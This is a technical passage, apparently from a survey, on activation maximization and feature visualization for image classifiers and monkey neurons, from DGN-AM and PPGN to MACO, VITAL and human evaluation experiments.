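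Tests on other ImageNet classifiers suggest that image quality depends on architecture. Quality was highest for CaffeNet, lower for GoogLeNet and lowest for a 50-layer ResNet, although the ResNet classified photographs most accurately. The generator approximately inverts CaffeNet's own layers, which may favour CaffeNet's units. The other networks are also deeper, which may weaken the gradient as it passes back through their layers. Whatever the cause, a worse picture does not establish that a ResNet unit encodes something less clear than a CaffeNet unit.

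DGN-AM produced plausible images for hidden units too. In the scene network, these images led to the same conclusions as an earlier method, which finds the important regions of photographs for people to label. For one unit that people had labelled as a detector of television screens, DGN-AM also drew people on television. The method drew the faces of people and animals poorly, so it can miss a feature that the generator cannot render well.

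In the most convincing cases, a synthesized image led to a prediction that held for real inputs. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no birds. The generator can draw birds, as its bramblings show, so it did not cause their absence. The researchers then removed the bird by hand from a photograph of a bird on a branch that the network had captioned correctly. The new caption still mentioned a bird. The network had apparently learned to associate branches with birds, an error that is hard to notice in photographs where the two appear together.

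The video network was a similar case. When the researchers synthesized 160-frame videos for its class units, the frames did not follow on from one another. They then shuffled the frames of real videos, and the network's classifications hardly changed.

### Searching for images that excite monkey neurons

Backpropagation is not possible through a living brain, so a search for a biological neuron's preferred image cannot use its gradient. *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) combined an fc6 generator with a genetic algorithm. The program turns a set of codes into images and shows them to an awake macaque while recording how strongly a neuron fires. It then recombines and mutates the codes whose images made the neuron fire most strongly to form the next set.

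Ponce and colleagues recorded from inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The evolved images made neurons fire more than large numbers of photographs did. They describe the images as complex combinations of shapes, colours and textures, some resembling animals. According to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, some also resembled nurses whom the monkey often met. The generator is unlikely to have learned those faces from ImageNet, but people easily see faces in ambiguous pictures. A firmer result is that a new image's similarity to the evolved ones predicted the neuron's response to it.

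Gradient-free search is also useful for network units. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) used units of convolutional networks as stand-ins for neurons, because testing the method as thoroughly on animals would have been impractical.

Later experiments in monkeys tested more directly what the prior supplies. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches for the same neuron side by side. One used the fc6 generator, whose images mostly look like textures, and the other used BigGAN, which draws photorealistic objects from a code of 256 numbers. In one session, the fc6 generator ended with a brown curved surface and BigGAN with a bird-like creature on grass. The neuron responded about equally to both. The curve also appeared in the bird's neck, so the neuron was probably responding to the curve, and BigGAN supplied the rest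 of the bird.

Across sessions, Wang and Ponce estimated which regions of the evolved images best accounted for each neuron's firing. The median correlation between these regions was 0.13 for two searches guided by the same neuron and 0.004 for searches guided by different neurons. The overlap is real but small, so most of what a viewer sees in such images depends on the generator.

How well each generator worked depended on the brain area:

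| Area | Successful searches, fc6 generator | Successful searches, BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (early) | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 (intermediate) | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex (late) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

For V1 neurons, BigGAN never found a significantly better image than the fc6 generator did. A prior restricted to whole objects is poorly suited to neurons that respond to simple patterns. For units in artificial networks, the fc6 generator reached higher activations than BigGAN in every layer that Wang and Ponce tested, even the final classification layer.

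### The same image from every start

A serious defect of DGN-AM is that searches for one unit tend to end at nearly the same image, whatever the starting code. For the "cardoon" unit, every image was a close-up of this thistle-like plant against a green background, with small differences in angle and in the number of flowers. The images resembled the nine photographs that activate the unit most, while randomly chosen cardoon photographs were much more varied.

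Erhan and colleagues had taken similar results from different starting points as a good sign that one picture could represent a unit. That interpretation fails here because the photographs in the class clearly show more than one kind of image. Maximizing two units at once gave some variety. For example, activating "American lobster" together with "candles" produced images of people eating a lobster from a plate. But the second unit also adds its own content to the image.

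### An energy with a learned prior

Later in 2016, Nguyen and colleagues set out to produce a varied set of images in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, or PPGN. They started from a joint probability of an image x and a class y, which factors as p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x). For a fixed class, Bayes' rule gives

p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x) / p(y) ∝ p(x) p(y|x).

Here p(y|x) is the classifier's probability for the class. Clamped sampling in the Montreal deep belief nets rested on the same product. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

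E(x) = −ln p(x) − ln p(y|x).

This is the familiar energy, with −ln p(x) as the regularizer and the log of the softmax probability in place of the raw score. For a hidden unit in a convolutional layer, the softmax runs over all channels at the same position.

The name "plug and play" refers to the sum, in which each requirement contributes one term and a researcher can exchange or add terms without retraining the generator. For example, to fill a hole in a photograph of a volcano, the researchers added the squared difference between the generated image and the photograph outside the hole. They could also replace the classifier with a captioning network, but the images were worse and included some fooling images.

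### The noisy update

Minimizing this energy would produce one image or a few. The researchers wanted samples, so they used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that change an image step by step so that the images visited follow a given distribution.

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm in its simplest form adds random noise to the current image and compares the probability density before and after. It always accepts an increase. It accepts a decrease with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old, and otherwise keeps the old image. Since most random changes make a picture less natural, it makes slow progress. Langevin sampling adds a push towards higher density:

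x ← x + (σ²/2) ∂ln p(x)/∂x + N(0, σ²).

Here N(0, σ²) is Gaussian noise with variance σ², drawn separately for each pixel value. The gradient is multiplied by half this variance so that the chain's samples follow p rather than a sharper or flatter version of it. The full algorithm also accepts or rejects each step to correct the errors caused by finite step size.

Nguyen and colleagues left out the rejection step, because it requires the density itself and their prior provides only a gradient. They also gave each part of the update its own multiplier:

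x ← x + ε₁ ∂ln p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂ln p(y|x)/∂x + N(0, ε₃²).

The ε₁ term moves the image towards natural images of any kind, the ε₂ term raises the class probability, and the noise encourages variety. The 2019 survey numbers the first two terms in the opposite order.

Earlier methods correspond to particular settings of the multipliers. A search without a prior, such as the gradient search for fooling images, uses (0, 1, 0). Adding a penalty on squared length, as in the Oxford class images, gives (λ, 1, 0). DGN-AM uses the same setting, but applies it to the code instead of the pixels. Blurring and other operations that are not the gradient of any penalty replace the ε₁ term. None of these methods adds noise, so variety in their images can come only from different starting points.

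### A denoiser as the gradient of the prior

The update requires the gradient of ln p(x), which nobody can write down for photographs. The researchers estimated it with a denoising autoencoder, the kind of network that the Montreal group had studied in 2009. Alain and Bengio had since shown what such a network learns when the damage is Gaussian noise with a small variance σ². If A(x) is the restored version of x, then

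∂ln p(x)/∂x ≈ (A(x) − x)/σ².

Denoising moves x towards more probable images, and dividing this move by the noise variance approximates the gradient of ln p(x). Suppose an image is a single number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The exact gradient is then −x, which is −2 at x = 2. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5, the best possible denoiser returns x/1.25, which is 1.6, so the estimate is (1.6 − 2)/0.25 = −1.6. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate is −1.98. Diffusion models, which later took over as the prior, use the same relation at many noise levels.

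Nguyen and colleagues tried several versions of this prior.

**PPGN-x** applies the denoiser to pixels. The images became blurrier over time and changed only slightly in hundreds of steps.

**PPGN-h** applies the denoiser to the fc6 code and uses the generator to draw the image. The denoiser has seven fully connected layers, which compress the code's 4,096 numbers to 500 and then expand them again. The images were about as good and as varied as those of DGN-AM, perhaps because the denoiser learned a poor model of the codes.

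Joint PPGN-h uses the generator as part of the denoiser. The generator G turns the code z into an image, and CaffeNet's first six layers, F, turn that image into a new code, so the denoiser is A(z) = F(G(z)). The researchers retrained the generator with noise on the pixels, the convolutional features and the code, and added a loss for recovering the code. This version moved between different images much faster than the earlier versions and produced better images.

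**Noiseless Joint PPGN-h** has the same structure, but its generator was trained without noise and with the original three losses. It produced the best images and most of the published ones.

| Version | ε₁ (prior) | ε₂ (class or unit) | ε₃ (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGN-x | 1 | 100,000 | 25.6 |
| PPGN-h | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Joint PPGN-h | 0.00001 | 1 | 1 on the code, plus noise on features and pixels |
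| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | 0.00001 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ |

### Does the procedure draw samples?

In every version, the multiplier of the class term is 100,000 times that of the prior term. True samples from p(x|y) would require equal multipliers. How much each term changes the image also depends on the size of its gradient, and the class gradient becomes small once the class probability is close to 1, so the prior can still have an effect. But the resulting distribution is no longer the one given by Bayes' rule.

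The noise also departs from the theory. For small steps, a chain with gradient multiplier ε and noise ε₃ follows a density proportional to exp(−βE(x)), where β = 2ε/ε₃². With the PPGN-h settings, β is 200,000 for the prior term and 20 billion for the class term. If two codes are equally probable under the prior, but one has a class probability of 0.999999 and the other 0.999998, the first should be about e²⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as probable under the chain. A step size of 1 may be too large for this formula to hold exactly, but with these settings the procedure is close to plain minimization.

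The two-pixel example from the start shows how much the noise level matters. Its density is a Gaussian centered at (3, 4) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Langevin sampling with a gradient multiplier of 0.1, the correct noise of 0.45, and no rejection step gives samples with a standard deviation of 1.03, so omitting rejection does little harm here. If the noise is 0.00001 instead, the standard deviation is about 0.00002, and every sample is practically at the energy minimum.

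The noiseless version adds noise on the order of 10⁻¹⁷, too small to change a number near 1 in ordinary double-precision arithmetic. "Plug and Play Generative Networks" acknowledges that a proper sampler needs noise, but reports that a tiny amount gave better and more varied images than larger amounts, which often made the images worse and did not reliably speed up movement between them. It calls the better results with little noise unsurprising, since the generator was trained without noise. Joint PPGN-h, which kept the noise at its training level, moved between images slightly faster than the noiseless version, but its images were slightly worse.

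Even without noise, the chain moves from one planetarium to another. The researchers varied ε₁ and found that this movement comes from the prior term. With ε₁ = 0, the chain stayed at the same image, as in DGN-AM. With a small ε₁ it moved between images of the class, and with a large one it drifted to images of any kind. If A(z) − z were exactly the gradient of ln p(z), small noiseless steps would settle at a minimum of the energy. But the researchers did not train this version's network as a denoiser, so A(z) − z need not be the gradient of anything, which may be why the chain keeps moving.

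PPGN is therefore better described as a wandering search through images that excite the unit than as a sampler. Each image is still informative because it excites the unit, but the proportions of different kinds of images are not. For example, if a tenth of the images generated for a face unit show dogs, dogs may not appear in a tenth of the natural images that excite it.

To show the variety within a class, the researchers ran ten chains of 200 steps, discarded every image with a class probability below 0.97 and drew 400 at random from the rest. This filter ignores the prior and does not affect where the chain goes next, so it does not replace the missing rejection step.

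### Quality and variety

Nguyen and colleagues compared their images with ImageNet photographs and with images from AC-GAN, a generator trained to draw images of a given class. Inception accuracy is the percentage of images that another classifier, Inception, assigns to the intended class. MS-SSIM measures how similar the images within a class are, so lower values mean more variety. The last column counts the classes whose images vary more than the least varied class of real photographs.

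| Images | Size in pixels | Inception accuracy | Inception Score | MS-SSIM | Sufficiently varied classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 256 × 256 | 76.1% | 210.4 | 0.10 | 999 of 1,000 |
| PPGN | 256 × 256 | 59.6% | 60.6 | 0.23 | 829 of 1,000 |
| PPGN, reduced | 128 × 128 | 54.8% | 47.7 | 0.25 | 770 of 1,000 |
| AC-GAN | 128 × 128 | 10.1% | not reported | not reported | 847 of 1,000 |

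PPGN's images were much more recognizable than AC-GAN's. As with the images of Santurkar and colleagues, part of this difference may come from optimizing images for one classifier and then scoring them with another. At equal size, fewer of PPGN's classes than AC-GAN's were sufficiently varied. Real photographs did much better on every measure. The comparison does not include DGN-AM, so the claim that PPGN gives more varied images than its predecessor rests on looking at the pictures, where the difference is plain for the cardoon.

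The most interesting results for understanding hidden units concern a channel in AlexNet's fifth layer that earlier work had identified as a face detector. For this channel, PPGN generated human faces from different angles, with and without hats, as well as masks and dog faces. It also generated houses whose windows resemble eye sockets, and something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. A single best image could not have shown this range. The houses suggest a specific error the network might make, which would be easy to check with photographs of such houses, just as the photograph with the bird removed confirmed the captioning network's mistake.

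## Changing the coordinates of the search: from Google's 2017 study to MACO and VITAL

A learned generator makes preferred images recognizable, but it also supplies much of what they show. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert at Google sought clear images without a learned model of images. They randomly altered the image before each gradient step and searched over spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of pixel values. They studied GoogLeNet and published an image for every channel so that readers did not have to rely on a selection. Google's summary of the study describes a progression from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects.

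### What to maximize

The activation s(x) in the energy can be that of one unit at one position or the sum over a whole channel, meaning the same filter at every position. The Google researchers used channels for most of their pictures. A channel target fills the image with the pattern, but it can hide the specific pattern a single unit responds to. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, by Cadena and colleagues at Tübingen, describes a unit that responds to a circular pattern at the top right of its region, with rays pointing to the bottom left. When Cadena and colleagues instead maximized the unit's average activation over all crops of a larger image, which is close to a channel target, they got a field of slanted edges without the circle.

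For classes, the Google researchers preferred raw scores to probabilities, as the Oxford group had. They also tried maximizing the logarithm of the probability, which is easier to optimize, and found the pictures no better. This favours the Oxford group's explanation, that maximizing a probability lowers the scores of rival classes, over the alternative that the search takes steps that are too small. But they reported only an impression, and still thought the softmax might simply be hard to optimize through.

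A target can also be a direction, which is a weighted sum of several units. Adding a "mosaic" unit to a "black and white" unit gave a black and white mosaic. Random directions often gave interpretable pictures, but less often than single units did. This partly answers Szegedy and colleagues, who had seen no difference between random directions and single units.

### Random transformations

Before each gradient step, the program pads the image and shifts it by up to 16 pixels. It then changes the size by up to 5 percent, rotates the image by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. If τ stands for one random combination of these changes, the energy is

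E(x) = −average over τ of s(τ(x)).

Jitter disturbs all parts of an image equally, whereas rotation and scaling disturb the edges most. A 5-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 9 pixels, which is enough to swap the light and dark stripes of a pattern that repeats every 18 pixels.

The effect is easiest to see for a linear unit with weights w. Transforming the image has nearly the same effect on w·x as applying the opposite transformation to the weights, so averaging over all transformations replaces w with a blurred copy of itself. The preferred image is blurred in the same way and loses fine detail, even if the unit depends on it. A deep unit is not linear, but the pattern it responds to must also be present in every altered copy of the image.

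### Frequencies and colours as coordinates

The gradient of a deep network contains a lot of fine detail. *Feature Visualization* attributes part of it to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, because these layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Changing the coordinates in which the search takes its steps can reduce this detail.

Let z be a list of new coordinates and T a matrix that turns them into an image, so that x = Tz. If g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, the chain rule gives Tᵀg as the gradient with respect to z. A step of size ε in z therefore moves the image by

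εTTᵀg,

whereas an ordinary step would move it by εg.

The Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of striped patterns. Each pattern has an orientation, a strength, a position and a frequency f, the number of times its stripes repeat across the image. If T only converts these patterns to pixels, TTᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, and only the size of the search's steps changes. The Google researchers changed the search further by scaling the frequencies to have equal energy. In photographs the strength of a pattern falls roughly as 1/f, so T multiplies frequency f by 1/f and TTᵀ multiplies it by 1/f². For equal gradients, frequency 1 then moves 10,000 times as far as frequency 100.

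In practice the ratio was probably smaller, because the 2017 search used Adam for its 2,560 steps. Adam divides each coordinate's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so all the entries of z move at about the same speed. T then slows frequency f by a factor of f. Frequency 1 therefore moves about 100 times as far as frequency 100, almost regardless of their gradients.

Colours need the same treatment because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. The researchers measured these correlations in the training images and chose T so that TTᵀ equals the colours' covariance matrix. Suppose red and green each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A gradient of (1, 1), which brightens both, moves the colours by (1.9, 1.9). A gradient of (1, −1), which makes the pixel redder and less green, moves them by only (0.1, −0.1).

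TTᵀ approximates the covariance of photographs for both frequencies and colours, so each step goes furthest in the directions photographs vary most. This is a kind of prior, but it acts on the steps and does not appear in the energy.

### The same minima by another route

At a minimum of the energy, the gradient with respect to x is zero, so Tᵀ times that gradient is also zero. If T is invertible, the reverse also holds, so the change of coordinates neither creates nor removes minima, whereas a blur or a smoothness penalty moves them. The change of coordinates can still affect the resulting image in two ways.

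Changing the coordinates can change the resulting image if the search stops early. For example, a two-pixel unit with weights (3, 4) and a penalty of half the squared length has its energy minimum at (3, 4). Suppose the search uses the sum and difference of the pixels as coordinates, with the difference (the fine detail) scaled by 1/10. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of one half, it reaches about (3.47, 3.52) after ten steps. The overall brightness is almost right, but the difference between the pixels is nearly missing. After 1,000 steps, the image is (3.00, 4.00) to two decimals.

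The other possibility is that the search ends in a different minimum. Let a be the strength of a coarse pattern and b the strength of a fine one, with energy

E = ½(a⁴ + b⁴) − a² − b² + 2a²b².

This energy has equally low minima at (1, 0), which shows only the coarse pattern, and at (0, 1), which shows only the fine pattern. From the starting point (0.1, 0.2), small ordinary gradient steps lead to (0, 1). If T scales b by 1/10, b moves at a hundredth of its former speed, a grows first, and the search ends at (1, 0).

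The researchers could not tell which of these effects mattered more. Their pictures kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that the search had not converged. The new coordinates still seemed to reduce fine detail when all other regularizers were switched off.

Stopping the search early also has much the same effect as adding a penalty. If the search starts near z = 0 and takes a limited number of steps, z stays fairly short. Its squared length is the sum, over all frequencies f, of f² times the squared strength of that frequency, which is close to Mahendran and Vedaldi's total-variation penalty with squared differences. The coordinates therefore favour smooth images when the search stops early, but a longer search will eventually produce fine detail if the gradient keeps pushing towards it.

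### Units that respond to several kinds of image

Even with better coordinates, each search produces one picture. To show the different kinds of image a unit responds to, one can vary the starting image or add to the energy a term that rewards variety.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, varied the search's starting image. For each class they took about 1,300 training photographs and recorded the 4,096 activations in the network's last hidden layer. They compressed each list of activations to two numbers, so that photographs with similar activations lay close together, and split the photographs into ten clusters. They then ran an ordinary search, with total variation and jitter, from the average of the 15 photographs nearest each cluster's centre.

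For "bell pepper" this gave separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers. For "grocery store" it gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. The network's top label for some of the grocery store pictures was custard apple or fig, with grocery store second, much as it is for photographs of fruit displays in that class. For hidden units, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation images or patches that excited each unit most, and concluded that units in higher layers respond to more kinds of image.

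The starting images weaken that conclusion. An average of 15 photographs already contains typical colours and a rough layout, and a search that stops at a nearby minimum will keep some of that colour and layout. The procedure also returns as many pictures as the researcher asks for, even if the unit responds to only one kind of image. *Feature Visualization* says the approach had "limited success".

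The Google researchers instead optimized several images together and added a term to the energy:

E(x₁, …, xₙ) = −Σₐ s(xₐ) + λ Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), summed over all pairs a ≠ b.

Here Gₐ is a table with one entry for every pair of filters in a layer. Each entry is the product of the two filters' activations at each position, summed over image a. The cosine is 1 when two tables are proportional and lower otherwise. The sum doesn't record where things are, so moving a ball across the image barely changes the table. The term therefore rewards differences in texture more than differences in position.

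Besides showing that the apparent dog's head was fur, the term revealed four curved patterns that excite one unit and several types of ball that excite another. A third unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. But pushing the images to differ can add things the unit does not need, such as eyes, or divide the content unnaturally between images. A person might want footballs in one picture and golf balls in another, but the term does not require that split.

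Cadena and colleagues rewarded distance more directly. Their energy for a batch of images is

E = −Σₐ s(xₐ) − α Σₐ ln p(xₐ) − λ min d(xₐ, x_b).

The prior p comes from PixelCNN++, a network that predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and d is the distance between two images' activations in the preceding layer. Each image has a fixed norm. The method also divides the gradient at frequency f by √f, which changes the coordinates of the search less strongly than in the 2017 study.

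They used the smallest distance in the batch because the average can be high even when the images have little variety. Suppose six images lie on the ring of striped patterns that excite a complex cell equally well. If they are evenly spaced, the average angle between two images is 108 degrees. If three sit at one point and three at the opposite point, the average is still 108 degrees, but a viewer sees only two distinct images. The smallest angle is 60 degrees in the first arrangement and 0 in the second.

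Their test on a model complex cell may explain why, in the Montreal experiments, units that looked like complex cells still seemed to have a single best image. The model responded to stripes in any position with at least 80 percent of its maximum activation, but one position was best because the model's parts were slightly uneven. Without the distance term, four of six searches found that image. With a suitable λ, the six images covered the whole range of positions. Searches from different random starts can therefore agree even when a unit is broadly invariant.

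For VGG-19, the Tübingen researchers raised λ as far as they could while keeping the average activation above 90 percent of the maximum. In one layer of 256 units, this increased the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100. The highest factors may partly reflect batches of images that were almost identical to begin with. The same architecture with random weights showed much less invariance, so VGG-19 must have learned it. ResNet-50 had far fewer units that ignored the position of a texture, although its accuracy is comparable. A single best image per unit would not have revealed this difference.

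### Fixing the strength of every frequency

The 2017 recipe worked less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues used it to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into squares and lets every square exchange information with all the others. The pictures contained much more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do. The researchers had not seen this with older networks such as VGG. They suggest that scaling the frequencies no longer holds back fine detail in very deep models, which fits the analysis above, since scaling only slows the build-up of fine detail. They did not establish why newer networks drive the search so strongly towards it. Cutting the image into squares may contribute, because it amounts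 to a filter that skips many positions at a time.

Their method, MACO, separates each striped pattern's strength r from its phase φ, which sets where the stripes fall. The program averages the strength of every pattern over ImageNet photographs and keeps these averages fixed. It then searches over the phases alone:

φ* = arg max, over φ, of the average over τ of s(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))),

where F⁻¹ converts the patterns to pixels. Edges and shapes depend mostly on phase, because an edge forms where many patterns line up. Fel and colleagues cite psychological experiments suggesting that people also rely more on phase when they recognize objects.

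Unlike an invertible T, this constraint does change the best image. The squared length of an image is proportional to the sum of the squared strengths of its patterns, so MACO fixes the length, as Erhan and colleagues did, but separately for each frequency and orientation. For a linear unit the activation is proportional to

Σ r_f |w_f| cos(φ_f − θ_f),

where |w_f| and θ_f are the strength and phase of pattern f in the weights. The best phase is θ_f for every pattern. The preferred image is therefore the unit's filter with its own strengths replaced by those of an average photograph.

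This replacement matters when a unit responds only to fine stripes. The coarse patterns have |w_f| = 0, so their phases do not affect the unit, but they still appear in the image at full strength, with their random starting phases. Averaged strengths contain no recognizable objects such as dogs or grass, so MACO adds far less recognizable content than a generator does, but the coarse patterns can still hide what the unit responds to. To help with this, Fel and colleagues add up the gradients at each pixel during the search and make the regions with small totals transparent.

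MACO makes only two random changes at each step. It adds noise, and it crops and enlarges a region that is typically about a quarter of the image. The table below compares 500 class pictures from each method, with the 2017 method using its usual ten transformations. Each cell gives MACO's result first. The last column gives the average accuracy of six other classifiers on the pictures.

| Network studied | Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | Distance from class photographs (lower is better) | Accuracy of other classifiers |
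|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 230.7 against 250.3 | 1,473 against 1,815 | 81% against 40% |
| ViT | 241.7 against 257.8 | 1,097 against 1,817 | 64% against 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 312.7 against 318.2 | 1,248 against 1,837 | 91% against 38% |

MACO did better than the 2017 method throughout. A further test on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, suggests that this advantage comes from combining the fixed strengths with random crops. Without the crops and noise, MACO's Fréchet distance rose from about 208 to 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 that the 2017 method scored without its transformations. The class score rose from about 5 to 11.7 as the images became less natural, so the more natural images excite the unit much less.

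Fel and colleagues also tested whether the pictures help people. They analysed the answers of 174 participants, who saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different square covered, and chose the copy they thought would excite a class unit more. Some participants also saw preferred images of the unit. In a pilot study, people without any preferred images were right 83 percent of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. For the main study, the researchers moved that square to another object or another part of the same object.

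Seeing MACO's pictures multiplied participants' odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with seeing no preferred images, or by 2 with the transparency added. Doubling the odds would raise a participant's accuracy from 60 percent to 75 percent. The pictures made with the 2017 method gave no significant improvement over seeing none. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to understand. All the units were class units, such as "broccoli" and "llama", so participants who recognized the object could use what they already knew about it, and the result therefore does not show that MACO helps with hidden units.

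The researchers acknowledge another limit. If a network relies on patterns that are rare in photographs, a faithful picture may need strengths that differ from those found in photographs, and MACO does not allow this.

### Matching the statistics of real images

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, moved further from the original search by dropping the activation from the energy. They look for an image whose activations in several layers are distributed like those of real images:

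E(x) = Σ (mismatch in each layer) + α(total variation + length of x).

The real images for a class are 50 random training photographs. For a hidden unit, they are the 50 patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

To measure the mismatch, the program sorts the activations of each channel. Suppose a channel has four positions, and two real images give it the sorted activations (0, 1, 1, 6) and (0, 1, 3, 6), which average to (0, 1, 2, 6). The synthesized image gives (5, 0, 9, 1). The program assigns the largest target to the position with the largest activation, the second largest to the second largest, and so on. The targets are then (2, 0, 6, 1), and the mean squared difference between activations and targets is 4.5. The gradient lowers the 5 and the 9 without moving them. Matching sorted activations discourages repetition, because an image with ten dog heads has too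 many positions with a high activation. The mismatch does not depend on where the high activations are, which may be one reason VITAL still has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

Using real images brings back the problem of the bird on the branch. If birds often stand on grass, matching the statistics of bird photographs will add grass to the picture of a beak unit. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply every activation by its relevance. They compute relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a unit's activation backwards and divides it among the earlier units according to how much each contributed. Grass that does not contribute to the beak unit's activation gets a relevance near zero, so it has little effect on the comparison.

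In the main test, CLIP, a network that matches images with written descriptions, classified each picture. The table gives the percentage it classified correctly. DeepInversion, an earlier method, also matches activation statistics but maximizes the class score as well.

| Network studied | Real photographs | VITAL | DeepInversion | MACO | 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.1 | 66.6 | 29.9 | 12.9 | 6.7 |
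| DenseNet-121 | 70.6 | 58.7 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 63.5 | not tested | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| ViT-L/16 | 64.8 | 68.2 | not tested | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/32 | 65.8 | 56.0 | not tested | 17.5 | 10.3 |

VITAL's class pictures are clearly the most recognizable, but this is weak evidence that they show what the class unit encodes. The standard energy for classes does not include the unit. The label only determines which photographs supply the statistics, so two class units with different weights would get the same picture if they shared the same photographs and earlier layers. When Görgün and colleagues added relevance to the class pictures, the one for "agaric" kept the mushroom's cap and the colour of its spore print and lost the rest. They describe this as a trade-off between making pictures easy for people to understand and keeping them faithful to the network's reasoning.

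The scores of the older methods also vary between research groups. In this comparison, ResNet-50 recognized 29 percent of the MACO pictures made from its own class units. In the tests by Fel and colleagues, other classifiers recognized more than 80 percent of the pictures made from a similar network. The two groups used different image sizes and versions of the network, and neither comparison shows which difference is responsible.

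For 90 hidden units of ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues compared the activation produced by each method's pictures with that produced by the 50 photographs that excite the unit most. VITAL's pictures excited the unit more than the photograph did in about 56 percent of pairings, compared with 26 percent for MACO and 31 percent for the 2017 method. The older methods are designed to maximize activation, but their pictures usually excited the unit less than the photographs did. This suggests that their constraints and transformations reduce activation considerably, as in the FlexiViT test.

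In one study, 58 people rated how well pictures matched a class name or the patches that excite a hidden unit, and described other pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The task with patches favours VITAL, because it builds its pictures from the statistics of such patches. The free descriptions are better evidence of clarity, because participants had no label to guide them. Their descriptions of VITAL's pictures were closer to the true class name than their descriptions of the other methods' pictures. VITAL also came first in a separate test in which people chose between options.

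### Old regularizers and sparse autoencoder features

VITAL still includes total variation and jitter alongside its new mismatch term. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, likewise combined Fourier coordinates with random shifts, scaling and rotation. They applied this method to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. All four produced spotted red and black patterns for "ladybug", but the transformer's pictures were more diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to how transformers combine information from the whole image. Another possible cause is the high-frequency problem that Fel and colleagues found, which would come from the search as well as the network.

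Their published algorithm does not scale the frequencies. Without scaling, plain gradient steps in Fourier coordinates are equivalent to steps in pixels. Any gain in clarity therefore probably comes from the random transformations, unless the program contains a scaling that the algorithm omits.

Researchers have also begun to apply activation maximization to features that no single unit encodes. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of patterns, called features, and represents a layer's activations as a sum of a few of them. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained a linear version on a ResNet-18. Each feature's strength is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so the gradient passes through the autoencoder to the pixels as it would for any other direction. For a feature that was most active on golf balls, the image changed from noise to round shapes and then to objects with a golf ball's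 dimpled texture.

Flovik then checked the features by changing the network's final weights. Strengthening the golf ball feature changed the network's answer from "church" to "golf ball" for a picture that contained both. Suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on other classes. These edits show that the features influence the network's decisions, which a clear visualization cannot show by itself. This was an easy case because the network distinguished only a few very different classes, most of which had one dominant feature. On CIFAR-100, a more varied collection of photographs, classes shared more features and the edits had larger side effects.

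## Experiments on whether people understand a unit from its preferred image

A feature can influence a network's decisions even if people can't tell from its picture what it responds to. Testing whether the picture helps people understand the feature requires experiments with them. For a decade after the Montreal report, researchers mostly judged the preferred images of hidden units by eye. In 2020, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced a task with right and wrong answers in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*.

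### The two-choice task

The participant sees reference images for a unit, usually nine that excite it strongly and nine that excite it as little as possible. These can be synthetic images or photographs. Two new photographs then appear, and the participant guesses which one excites the unit more. Participants need no knowledge of neural networks, because the experimenter can describe the exciting images as a computer program's favourites.

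Guessing gives an accuracy of 50 percent. If a participant knows the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2.

An accuracy of 82 percent therefore corresponds to knowing 64 percent of the answers, and an accuracy of 92 percent to knowing 84 percent.

If people do much better with the reference images than without them, the images must contain useful information about the unit. But success doesn't prove that people have identified what the unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to feathers, and the two new photographs show a parrot and a bus. Someone who thinks the unit responds to beaks will also choose the parrot. The task also provides little evidence about photographs that excite the unit moderately, since the two new photographs usually come from opposite extremes.

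### Synthetic images against photographs

Borowski and colleagues studied GoogLeNet and made their synthetic images with Google's 2017 method. They treated each channel as one unit and averaged its activation over all positions. In their first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels. The researchers drew 36 of these at random from nine layers and chose the other nine because their images looked interpretable. One of the new photographs ranked between 91st and 110th in activation among the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, and the other was among the 20 lowest.

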